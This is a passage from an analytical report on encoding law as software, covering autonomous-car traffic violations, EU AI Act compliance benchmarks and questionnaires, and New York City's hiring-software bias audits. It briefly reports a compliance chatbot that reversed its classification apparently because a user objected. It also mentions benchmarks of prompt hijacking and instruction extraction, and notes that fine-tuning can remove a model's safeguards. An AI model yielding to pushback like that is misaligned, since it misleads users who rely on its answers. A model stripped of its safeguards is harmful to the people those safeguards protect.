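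Tesla had written a precise exception that the law does not contain, though many drivers behave as if it did. The exception may have served the purpose of the stop sign fairly well, since Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. But it depended on the car detecting everyone nearby, and a full stop gives the car and other people time to correct a mistake. Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and then agreed to disable the function. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2022). A year later, Tesla recalled nearly 363,000 vehicles, and incomplete stops were again among the reasons, according to Fortune (2023).

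### Waymo and the school buses

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In Texas, drivers must wait until the bus moves, its driver waves them through or its warning signals stop. In October 2025, after media reports of a violation in Georgia by one of Waymo's driverless taxis, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened the investigation described in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Texas officials reported 19 more cases, according to CBT News. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to a letter from the Austin school district quoted by Government Technology.

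*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the cars had stopped or were stopping before they drove on, so the software evidently had some rule about school buses or obstacles. It may have encoded the duty to stop but not the duty to stay stopped until the signals were off, and so treated the bus like a parked van that a car may pass after a pause. Or it may have had the right rule but failed to detect that the signals were still on.

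Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, its filing with NHTSA, states that no collisions had occurred and that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. This resembles the argument for allowing the rolling stop. The school district counted further violations after Waymo updated the software, and the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining another from 12 January 2026. One update would probably have corrected a missing "until", so that was probably not the only fault.

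### A closed freeway

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a section of U.S. Route 101 that was closed for construction (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones in a statement to KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrections. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

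The law already barred drivers from entering a closed road or ignoring the police, so the cars most likely failed to recognize the situation. Workers mark a closure with cones, signs and parked trucks, in a different arrangement each time, and the car's map still shows an open lane. A traffic break may have no sign at all, so drivers have to understand what the patrol cars are doing. Prakken had warned of this problem in 2017, when Google's cars could detect police officers and avoid them but could not recognize them as people to obey. A formula that ranks an officer's instructions above all other rules has no effect if the car doesn't detect the instructions.

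### Who gets the ticket

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. Under state law AB 1777 and new DMV rules, police can now cite the car, as California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* explains, and the notice goes to the manufacturer. In 2017, Texas had instead made the owner of the driving system the operator for the purposes of traffic law.

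A ticket may make a human driver more careful, but it works less well for a fleet, because every car runs the same software and will repeat the mistake until somebody changes it. The stronger sanctions therefore apply to the whole fleet. The federal regulator can treat a breach of traffic law as a defect and press for a recall, as it did with Tesla, and California can restrict or suspend a company's permit.

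California's new rules also make one kind of order easier for a car to recognise. According to Sierra Daily News, emergency officials can send manufacturers the boundaries of a temporary restricted area, which cars must leave or avoid. The software only has to compare the car's position with those boundaries, without interpreting cones or hand signals. But this helps only if an official has set the boundaries before the car arrives.

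## The EU AI Act turned into tests, questionnaires and numeric thresholds

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems contain hardly any numbers, whereas traffic law gives an encoder speed limits and braking distances to start from. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system. A company that builds software to rank job applicants needs to know what these phrases mean before it sells the software. Courts can't settle that yet, because the articles don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Lawniczak's formulas represent all these requirements with a single predicate. Other researchers, software companies and standards bodies have tried to work out when that predicate is true.

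### From legal duties to 66 checks

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides the duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification activities. It draws the activities from ISO standards, the GDPR, a manual for auditors and research papers. Each activity is either a control, which examines an organisation's procedures and documents, or a test, which measures how something behaves. The paper labels 53 activities as controls and 13 as tests.

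Human oversight has seven controls but no test. Under one control, an assessor confirms that an operator can take over at any time while the system is running. Another calls for logs that nobody can secretly alter. None of the seven covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, although Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of it. A recruiter who could override every ranking but approves each one after two seconds would pass. An assessor could test for this by planting some absurd rankings and counting how many the recruiter catches. Three of the seven controls concern users' consent and preferences, which Article 14 doesn't mention.

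For accuracy under Article 15, the assessor reviews whether the model's confidence scores are "appropriately aligned with model performance". This property is calibration, which differs from accuracy. A model that is right about 60% of applicants and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but few employers would call it accurate. The check also leaves the article's hardest word undefined, so somebody still has to decide what "appropriately" means. A separate activity on technical documentation calls for performance figures but sets no minimum.

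Buscemi and colleagues tried the mapping on software that detects cyberattacks inside vehicles made by the Swedish manufacturer Scania. According to the entry under manual override, engineers and operators can override the software's decisions "during development", but the control concerns operation. According to the one under calibration, the performance metrics include confidence intervals and the thresholds are adjustable. Neither fact shows that the confidence scores are right. Calibration curves could show this, and the plan for the technical documentation includes them.

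The mapping helps make assessments comparable, because two assessors who follow it will look at the same things. It is not meant to set the standard they apply, and Buscemi and colleagues explicitly allow other ways of dividing up the duties.

### Article 15 as a benchmark score

A test suite called COMPL-AI goes as far as producing numbers. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, matched the Act's principles to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for language models. Their treatment of cyberattacks shows how a legal phrase becomes a score:

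1. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance.
2. Guldimann and colleagues turn this into a requirement on the language model alone, and concentrate on attacks that arrive as text. This drops attacks on the rest of the system, such as a stolen administrator's password.
3. They choose two collections of handwritten attacks. In one, the attacker tries to hijack the model's task or make it reveal hidden instructions. The other has 14 scenarios in which the model must keep to certain rules. This step adds a fixed list of attacks, so it says little about attacks that somebody invents later.
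4. The software turns the results into a score between 0 and 1. When the suite came out in October 2024, Reuters reported scores for prompt hijacking of 0.42 for Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.38 for Mistral's 8x7B Instruct.

Those models are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest. The method's main gap would remain with newer models. The Act requires an appropriate level, which depends on what the system is for, but the benchmarks have no pass mark. A model that such attacks often succeed against may be safe enough in a tool that reads only its owner's files, but dangerous in one that reads applications from strangers.

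The survey *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that none of the 12 models tested on about 27 benchmarks fully complied with the Act. Guldimann and colleagues draw the same conclusion, but there was no pass mark, so it is hard to know what full compliance would have meant. They warn that their assessments have no legal force. Their more specific findings are better supported. The smaller models did badly on robustness, nearly all models had difficulty with fairness, and some benchmarks, such as those for privacy, were too crude to support firm conclusions.

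Several of their other measures can also give a different answer from the law.

| What the law requires | What COMPL-AI measures | Where the two come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50: people know that they are dealing with an AI system | How often the model denies being human in 74 scenarios with yes/no questions | A chatbot that admits it only when asked gets full marks |
| Article 53: the provider has a policy for complying with copyright law | Whether the model reproduces text from copyrighted books | A provider without any policy can pass |
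| Article 13: deployers can interpret the system's output | Calibration | A well-calibrated model may give no reasons for its answers |
| Article 13: deployers learn how accurate the system is | General tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding | A model can pass exams and still rank job applicants badly |

In the third row, Guldimann and colleagues measure interpretability by calibration, which Buscemi and colleagues use to measure accuracy. An evaluator groups the model's answers by confidence and compares each group's confidence with its share of correct answers. If the model was 80% sure of each of 100 answers and got 60 right, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points. A company that followed both translations could submit the same figures as evidence of accuracy and of interpretability. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that calibration misses part of interpretability, and they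 chose it because the tools for explaining large models do not yet work well enough.

Guldimann and colleagues also acknowledge that COMPL-AI has no benchmark for explainability or human oversight. They omit oversight because they read it as a requirement on whole systems and the people around them, not on the model itself. That reading is defensible, but a company that looks only at its COMPL-AI scores will learn nothing about its human oversight.

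### Questionnaires that stop at the risk class

Running benchmarks requires an engineer, so a small company is more likely to start with a free questionnaire on the web. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* examined 12 tools, selected from 45 that the researchers inspected in September 2025. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two, including COMPL-AI, analyse test results or documents. The European Commission runs one of the questionnaires, and another had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

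The researchers wrote six scenarios, one for each main outcome under the Act:

- software that reads employees' emotions at work (prohibited)
- software that screens CVs (high-risk)
- an online shop's chatbot (subject to transparency duties)
- a general-purpose model that other companies can build on (subject to its own chapter)
- a spam filter (minimal risk)
- a model used only for research (outside the Act)

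They put each scenario through all eight questionnaires, which gave them 48 reports. They also recorded which articles each of the 12 tools covered.

| Articles | Subject | Tools that cover them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | Prohibited practices; which systems are high-risk | 10 each |
| 50 and 51 | Transparency; which general-purpose models pose systemic risk | 9 each |
| 53 and 55 | Duties for general-purpose models | 7 and 6 |
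| 16 and 26 | Duties of providers and deployers | 6 and 5 |
| 9 to 15 | Requirements for high-risk systems, including oversight and accuracy | 4 or 5 each |
| 27 and 49 | Assessing the impact on fundamental rights; registration | 3 each |

Classification suits a questionnaire because a few questions about a system's purpose are often enough to settle it. Checking whether a company's training data are representative takes more than that. None of the eight questionnaires covers Article 15, so a company that uses one may learn that its product is high-risk without learning that the product must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". Some of the tools are offered only for classification, so the omission is hardly a fault in them. The count also overstates how well the chatbots cover the Act, because they are credited with most articles simply for discussing them when asked.

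The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained at least one of 213 hedging cues, such as "may", compared with 13% to 23% in collections of mostly scientific text. The researchers rightly describe this as a rough screening measure. Scientific papers and compliance reports serve different purposes, and a conditional duty needs conditional language. The tool with the highest rate, 92%, also wrote the shortest reports, averaging about three sentences, so a single "may" could move the rate for one of its reports by about 30 points. Still, the hedging doesn't seem to follow real doubt, since it was more common in reports on the spam filter (73%), which is about the easiest case under the Act, than in those on CV screening (49%).

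A second measure depends even more on definitions. Of 220 sentences containing words such as "must" or "should", 168 (76%) gave the reader no instruction to carry out. The share of unhelpful sentences falls to 15% if a plain statement of a duty counts as useful.

Some questionnaires also misstated the law. One treated any "real-time biometric identification" as prohibited, although the Act's ban covers remote identification in public places for law enforcement and has exceptions. A company with a lawful system could continue only by falsely answering that it did none of the listed things. None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent.

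The chatbots had a different weakness. In one conversation, a chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The new answer was right, but the chatbot seems to have changed it because of the objection, and a user with a weaker case could object too. One conversation doesn't show how often that would work. In another test, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose "prohibited", while the newer GPT-5, given the same prompt, correctly chose "high-risk". To find out how a company had reached its classification, an auditor would need to know which model the company had used and what the company had told it.

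Questionnaires give the same result whenever they receive the same answers, but someone has to update them when the law changes. A checker that still follows the AI Act's 2024 text is wrong on two points changed by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act. The regulation added a ban, effective from 2 December 2026, on certain systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. It also weakened the duty on AI literacy, so companies must now support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

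Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights. Under the amended text, the EU's AI Office must produce a template questionnaire for this assessment, including an automated tool. Deployers will be able to copy in relevant parts of the data protection assessment they have already made. This will avoid duplicate work, but it may also encourage them to treat questions about discrimination or free speech as questions about data.

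### The 10^25 threshold

In Article 51, the Act itself sets a numeric threshold for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. The article singles out models with "systemic risk", whose providers have extra duties to evaluate them for dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. According to the text in RGPD's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

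Engineers estimate this figure for a language model with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10^25, and the presumption applies. Software can make this comparison instantly, but only the provider knows the parameter and token counts for certain.

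The presumption works like a defeasible rule, because it holds unless the provider rebuts it. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue at the same time that its model is an exception. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that this argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model stays in the class. The threshold therefore determines who has to produce the evidence, but people still have to judge the risk.

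The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria for this decision, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The criteria include another numeric presumption, that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it.

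Legislators chose compute because developers can estimate it before they finish training, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models, but compute is only a rough guide to capability. Better training methods get the same capability out of less compute, and a small model can learn a good deal from the answers of a large one. Some models improve their answers by reasoning for longer, which uses compute after training and so doesn't count towards the threshold. A badly designed training run can also pass the 10^25 threshold and produce a mediocre model.

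The weakness is clearest when a company modifies someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25 operations. But a tiny fraction of that compute can be enough to train away a model's safeguards, which would make it much more dangerous.

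The fixed threshold also fits awkwardly with the idea of systemic risk. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission describes systemic risks as large-scale harms from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. The most advanced models change every few months, but the threshold stays at 10^25 until someone changes it. The Commission can do so without new legislation, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page notes that the threshold is under review. Raising it would exempt models that are no longer among the most advanced, even though they are as capable as before.

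A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, and lose almost nothing, much as a bank customer can deposit $9,900 to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. The Commission's power to designate models handles this better than the American law on structured deposits, because the Commission doesn't have to prove what the developer intended. But it has to notice the model on its own, since a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify it.

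### Harmonised standards

For high-risk systems, the Act leaves most of the detail to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that the Commission requests from European standards organisations. Here those are CEN and CENELEC, private associations of national standards bodies. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, so authorities must treat it as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* limits the presumption to the parts of Articles 9 to 15 that a standard covers. Providers may choose not to follow the standards, but they must then demonstrate compliance another way.

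Drafting of the standards has run late. According to slides from the Council of the European Union, the first deadline was April 2025 and the second August 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A draft can skip the final vote if it gets a positive result in the enquiry, the stage at which national members and others comment.

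| Standard | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In effect as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, sent to enquiry in May 2026; publication forecast for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, sent to enquiry in May 2026; publication forecast for May 2027 |

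The date in the first row comes from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and the forecasts come from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1* pages. EN 18286 is the first standard of its kind, and it tells a provider how to organise its work, for any kind of AI system in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything", but a provider that follows it still has to decide how accurate its own product should be.

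Late standards helped delay the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026 moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council blame the late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The standards are voluntary, so the duties in Articles 9 to 15 could in principle have applied without them, but the legislators evidently doubted that companies could comply at a reasonable cost using only the text of the Act.

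The new dates also affect which systems are exempt. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, as are further units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that sells hiring software to private employers therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

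The amended Act gives companies another way to meet the requirements for cybersecurity, one of the three qualities in Article 15. A high-risk system "shall be deemed to comply" with those requirements if it falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, and meets certain of that law's conditions. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the amendment repeats it to make it easier to find. The rule spares companies from proving the same thing twice. It also means some will satisfy part of the AI Act without anyone applying the AI Act's own wording to their product.

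### Who chooses the level

In 2021, when the Act was still a draft, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that standards bodies would do much of its real rule-making. This worried them because engineers and company representatives dominate these bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights. For example, a standard for software that detects skin cancer might allow it to miss 5% of tumours if it raised few false alarms. Although that figure looks technical, the people who voted for it would be trading some patients' lives against other patients' needless operations, without being accountable to an electorate.

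Defenders of the system can point to several safeguards. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it reviews the substance of each standard and gives the standard legal effect only if it accurately reflects the Act. JTC 21 has a task group to bring in groups that would otherwise be absent, and the enquiry is open to stakeholders. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if the standards are missing or inadequate. Defenders can also argue that Parliament could not sensibly vote on error rates for every kind of medical software.

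These answers are reasonable, but two are weaker than they look. The Commission can check whether a standard contradicts the Act, but where an article uses only the word "appropriate", many different numbers are compatible with it. Under the faster procedure, if the enquiry is positive and the vote is skipped, CEN and CENELEC deal with comments in the next version. If a patients' group objected to the 5% figure, it would take effect before they dealt with the objection.

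The objection is premature, because the only standard in effect sets requirements for an organisation's procedures and leaves the provider to choose an error rate. The provider's engineers may well know more about skin cancer software than a standards committee does. But they work for the company that has to pay for any improvement, and patients have no enquiry in which to comment on the error rate the engineers choose.

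## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's rules on hiring software specify exactly which figures an auditor must calculate, but set no level the figures must reach. An employer can therefore meet this fully computable duty without making its hiring any fairer. The AI Act, by contrast, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't specify how to measure it.

### An audit without a pass mark

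New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool, and what the tool will assess, at least ten business days beforehand. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

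For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants. In both cases:

impact ratio = rate for the group / rate for the group with the highest rate

The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women.

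Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job. The software scores them, and recruiters interview the 40 people with the highest scores.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 | |
| Above the median score | 104 (52%) | 96 (48%) | 48 / 52 = 0.92 |
| Interviewed | 30 (15%) | 10 (5%) | 5 / 15 = 0.33 |

If the tool only issues scores, the audit has to report the 0.92 but not the 0.33, so the published figure suggests near equality even though women receive a third as many interviews as men. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that the above-median measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They work for Holistic AI, a company that conducts these audits.

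Software can do the arithmetic. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a program that their audit firm, Eticas, built for the purpose. The employer's main duty is just as easy to write as a formula:

always, if the employer uses the tool to screen a candidate, then an independent auditor has audited the tool within the past year

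The impact ratio does not appear in this formula. The law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds, according to the official answers in NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). In one of the city's examples of a proper audit, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. Under this law, the employer could publish those results and keep using the tool. Other laws still forbid discrimination, but the department does not enforce them and refers such complaints to the city's human rights commission.

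### The four-fifths figure

Readers of these audits usually compare the ratios with 0.8, a figure from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The city based its calculation on the same section of the guidelines but left out the threshold.

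The guidelines also allow exceptions in both directions. Suppose a large employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.90, but the gap is about seven standard deviations, too large for chance to plausibly explain, so it may count as adverse impact. If a small employer selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is only 0.60, but chance could easily explain the gap.

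Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that computer scientists have turned this one part of the law into a general "disparate impact metric", which popular fairness software now includes. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look more closely, but people using the software can easily mistake 0.8 for the line between lawful and unlawful hiring.

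Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, an employer can defend a hiring method that has a disparate impact by showing that the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A fire department's strength test may pass far fewer women than men and still be lawful if firefighters need that strength. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would have served it as well. An auditor can't settle either point from selection rates, because both depend on what the job involves and what other methods exist. A tool that picked applicants at random would tend to select each group at a similar rate in a large sample, although it would measure nothing relevant to the job.

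The required ratios also cover only sex, race and ethnicity. In 2023, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, settled a case against a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected older applicants. A New York audit would not have measured this. Disability is harder to add than age because disabled applicants don't form one group with one selection rate. Software that scores speech may mark down someone who stammers but work well for someone who uses a wheelchair. The law often requires an adjustment for an individual applicant, and no comparison of averages would reveal that need.

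The rules let an auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's first worked example, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women. They are 17 of the 2,571 applicants, and the tool selected seven of them. If it had selected eight, their ratio would have been 0.90. Omitting a ratio that one more selection would change this much makes statistical sense, but here it would remove the only result that looks bad. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a careful reader could calculate the ratio.

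*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, argues that European law is even less suited to a fixed ratio. Courts applying EU equality law decide case by case which group is at a disadvantage, whom to compare it with and how large a gap matters. They have never settled on one threshold, and judges often rely on common sense more than on statistics. Wachter and colleagues still want companies to measure disparities. They propose a statistic that compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the accepted ones, among applicants who are otherwise similar, and they leave a judge to interpret the result. New York's audit figures are also published without a verdict, but Local Law 144 doesn't assign anyone to reach one.

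### A search of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether an ordinary applicant could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job postings of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked what the students found and, with help from the organisation Consumer Reports, emailed employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

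| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

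Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can tell whether 95% of these employers broke the law. The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, an open-textured phrase that the city's rules turn into a precise test. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and references 20% is therefore outside the law, although another employer using the same software may be covered.

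Outsiders can't see these weights, and the employer decides whether it meets the test. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may have concluded that its tool isn't covered, or may have an audit it keeps private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but not those that break the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply, so it no longer needed to publish anything.

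The precise test also makes creative compliance easy, since an employer can avoid the law by giving a score slightly less weight. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that industry lobbying shaped both the definition of a covered tool and the omission of age and disability from the audits.

### What the published audits contain

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found in the published audits were below 0.8. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Some of those auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search. All this suggests that employers publish mainly the favourable audits, although Wright and colleagues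 say their data cannot prove it.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because one audit contains many ratios (the city's first example has 23) and a single ratio below 0.8 puts the audit in the 53%.

They also found that 54% of the audits had some ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Most of the audit reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used test data, and one auditor generated the scores with a random-number function. Random scores hardly fit the rules, which define a scoring rate using scores the tool has calculated. But the department's only requirement for test data is that the summary explain where the data came from.

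Missing demographic data may matter more. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race. The rules leave these applicants out of the ratios, and the department forbids auditors to guess their group. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated how far the missing applicants could move each ratio. Suppose the employer in the invented example also had 60 applicants of unknown sex. If all 60 were women who scored below the median, the women's scoring rate would fall to 96 / 260, or 37%, and their impact ratio to 0.71. The ratio would rise to 1.15 if they were all women who scored above the median. Under such extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The figure drops to 28% if the unknown applicants are divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

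Even a complete audit may not show how a tool affects applicants at the employer that publishes it. Employers can pool their data, and one that has never used the tool may rely entirely on other companies' records, including records for different kinds of jobs. The same tool can affect the same groups differently at two companies if one sets a low cutoff and the other a high one.

### The Comptroller's review

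The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the department enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In a review published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

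The department had also looked at 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17 potential violations, concerning matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. The comparison shows that the department's checks were weak. It cannot show how many employers should have published an audit but did not, because all 32 companies, which came from lists compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, had published one.

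The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It had received so few complaints and done so little checking that it was unlikely to have seen much evidence. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

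### Changes in 2026

The department now has more capacity to investigate. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff, and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Its priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic decision-making tools affect the city's own employees but does not amend Local Law 144.

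Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes different approaches in Illinois and Connecticut. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. The law addresses results directly but leaves employers and courts to work out how to measure them. Connecticut requires employers to notify applicants but does not require bias audits.

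An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that such enforcement contradicts Title VII. Local Law 144 relied partly on employers' fear that publishing a bad ratio would attract the EEOC, so this shift in federal policy weakens the pressure to improve a tool. It may also make publishing less risky, though applicants can still sue.

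### Symbolic compliance or weak enforcement

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a theory of how compliance can become a matter of appearances, set out most fully in *Working Law* (2016). American civil rights law prohibited employers from discriminating but was vague about what they had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers promoted these as the proper way to comply, and judges came to accept them as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman and colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that this deference had grown over time.

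Most of the New York evidence doesn't fit this pattern, because Edelman's employers produced many visible signs of compliance and New York's have produced very few. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The difference is probably that a bias audit, unlike a grievance procedure, may contain numbers that an applicant's lawyer can quote in court. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for an employer at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer with a bad audit may therefore be better off keeping it private, especially when the department is unlikely to ask for it. Weak enforcement and a loosely policed scope explain the lack of published audits better than Edelman's theory does, though nobody can say how often failing to publish one is unlawful.

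The theory is a better fit for the small group that did publish. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' sex or race was unknown. The department's review of the 32 companies also resembles the deference Edelman found in judges, since the department apparently accepted most of the documents without much scrutiny. However, a lack of staff and expertise would have had the same effect.

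The evidence from New York comes from websites and a city agency, so it doesn't show whether courts will treat these audits as proof of fairness. Connecticut's new law may test this. Under that law, using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim, but courts can consider evidence that the employer tested for bias. A judge could ask what the employer tested and what it did about the results, or could just note that it had tested. In the invented example, the impact ratio of 0.92 would look reassuring to anyone who didn't ask who got the interviews.

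## Experiments in which several people encode the same law

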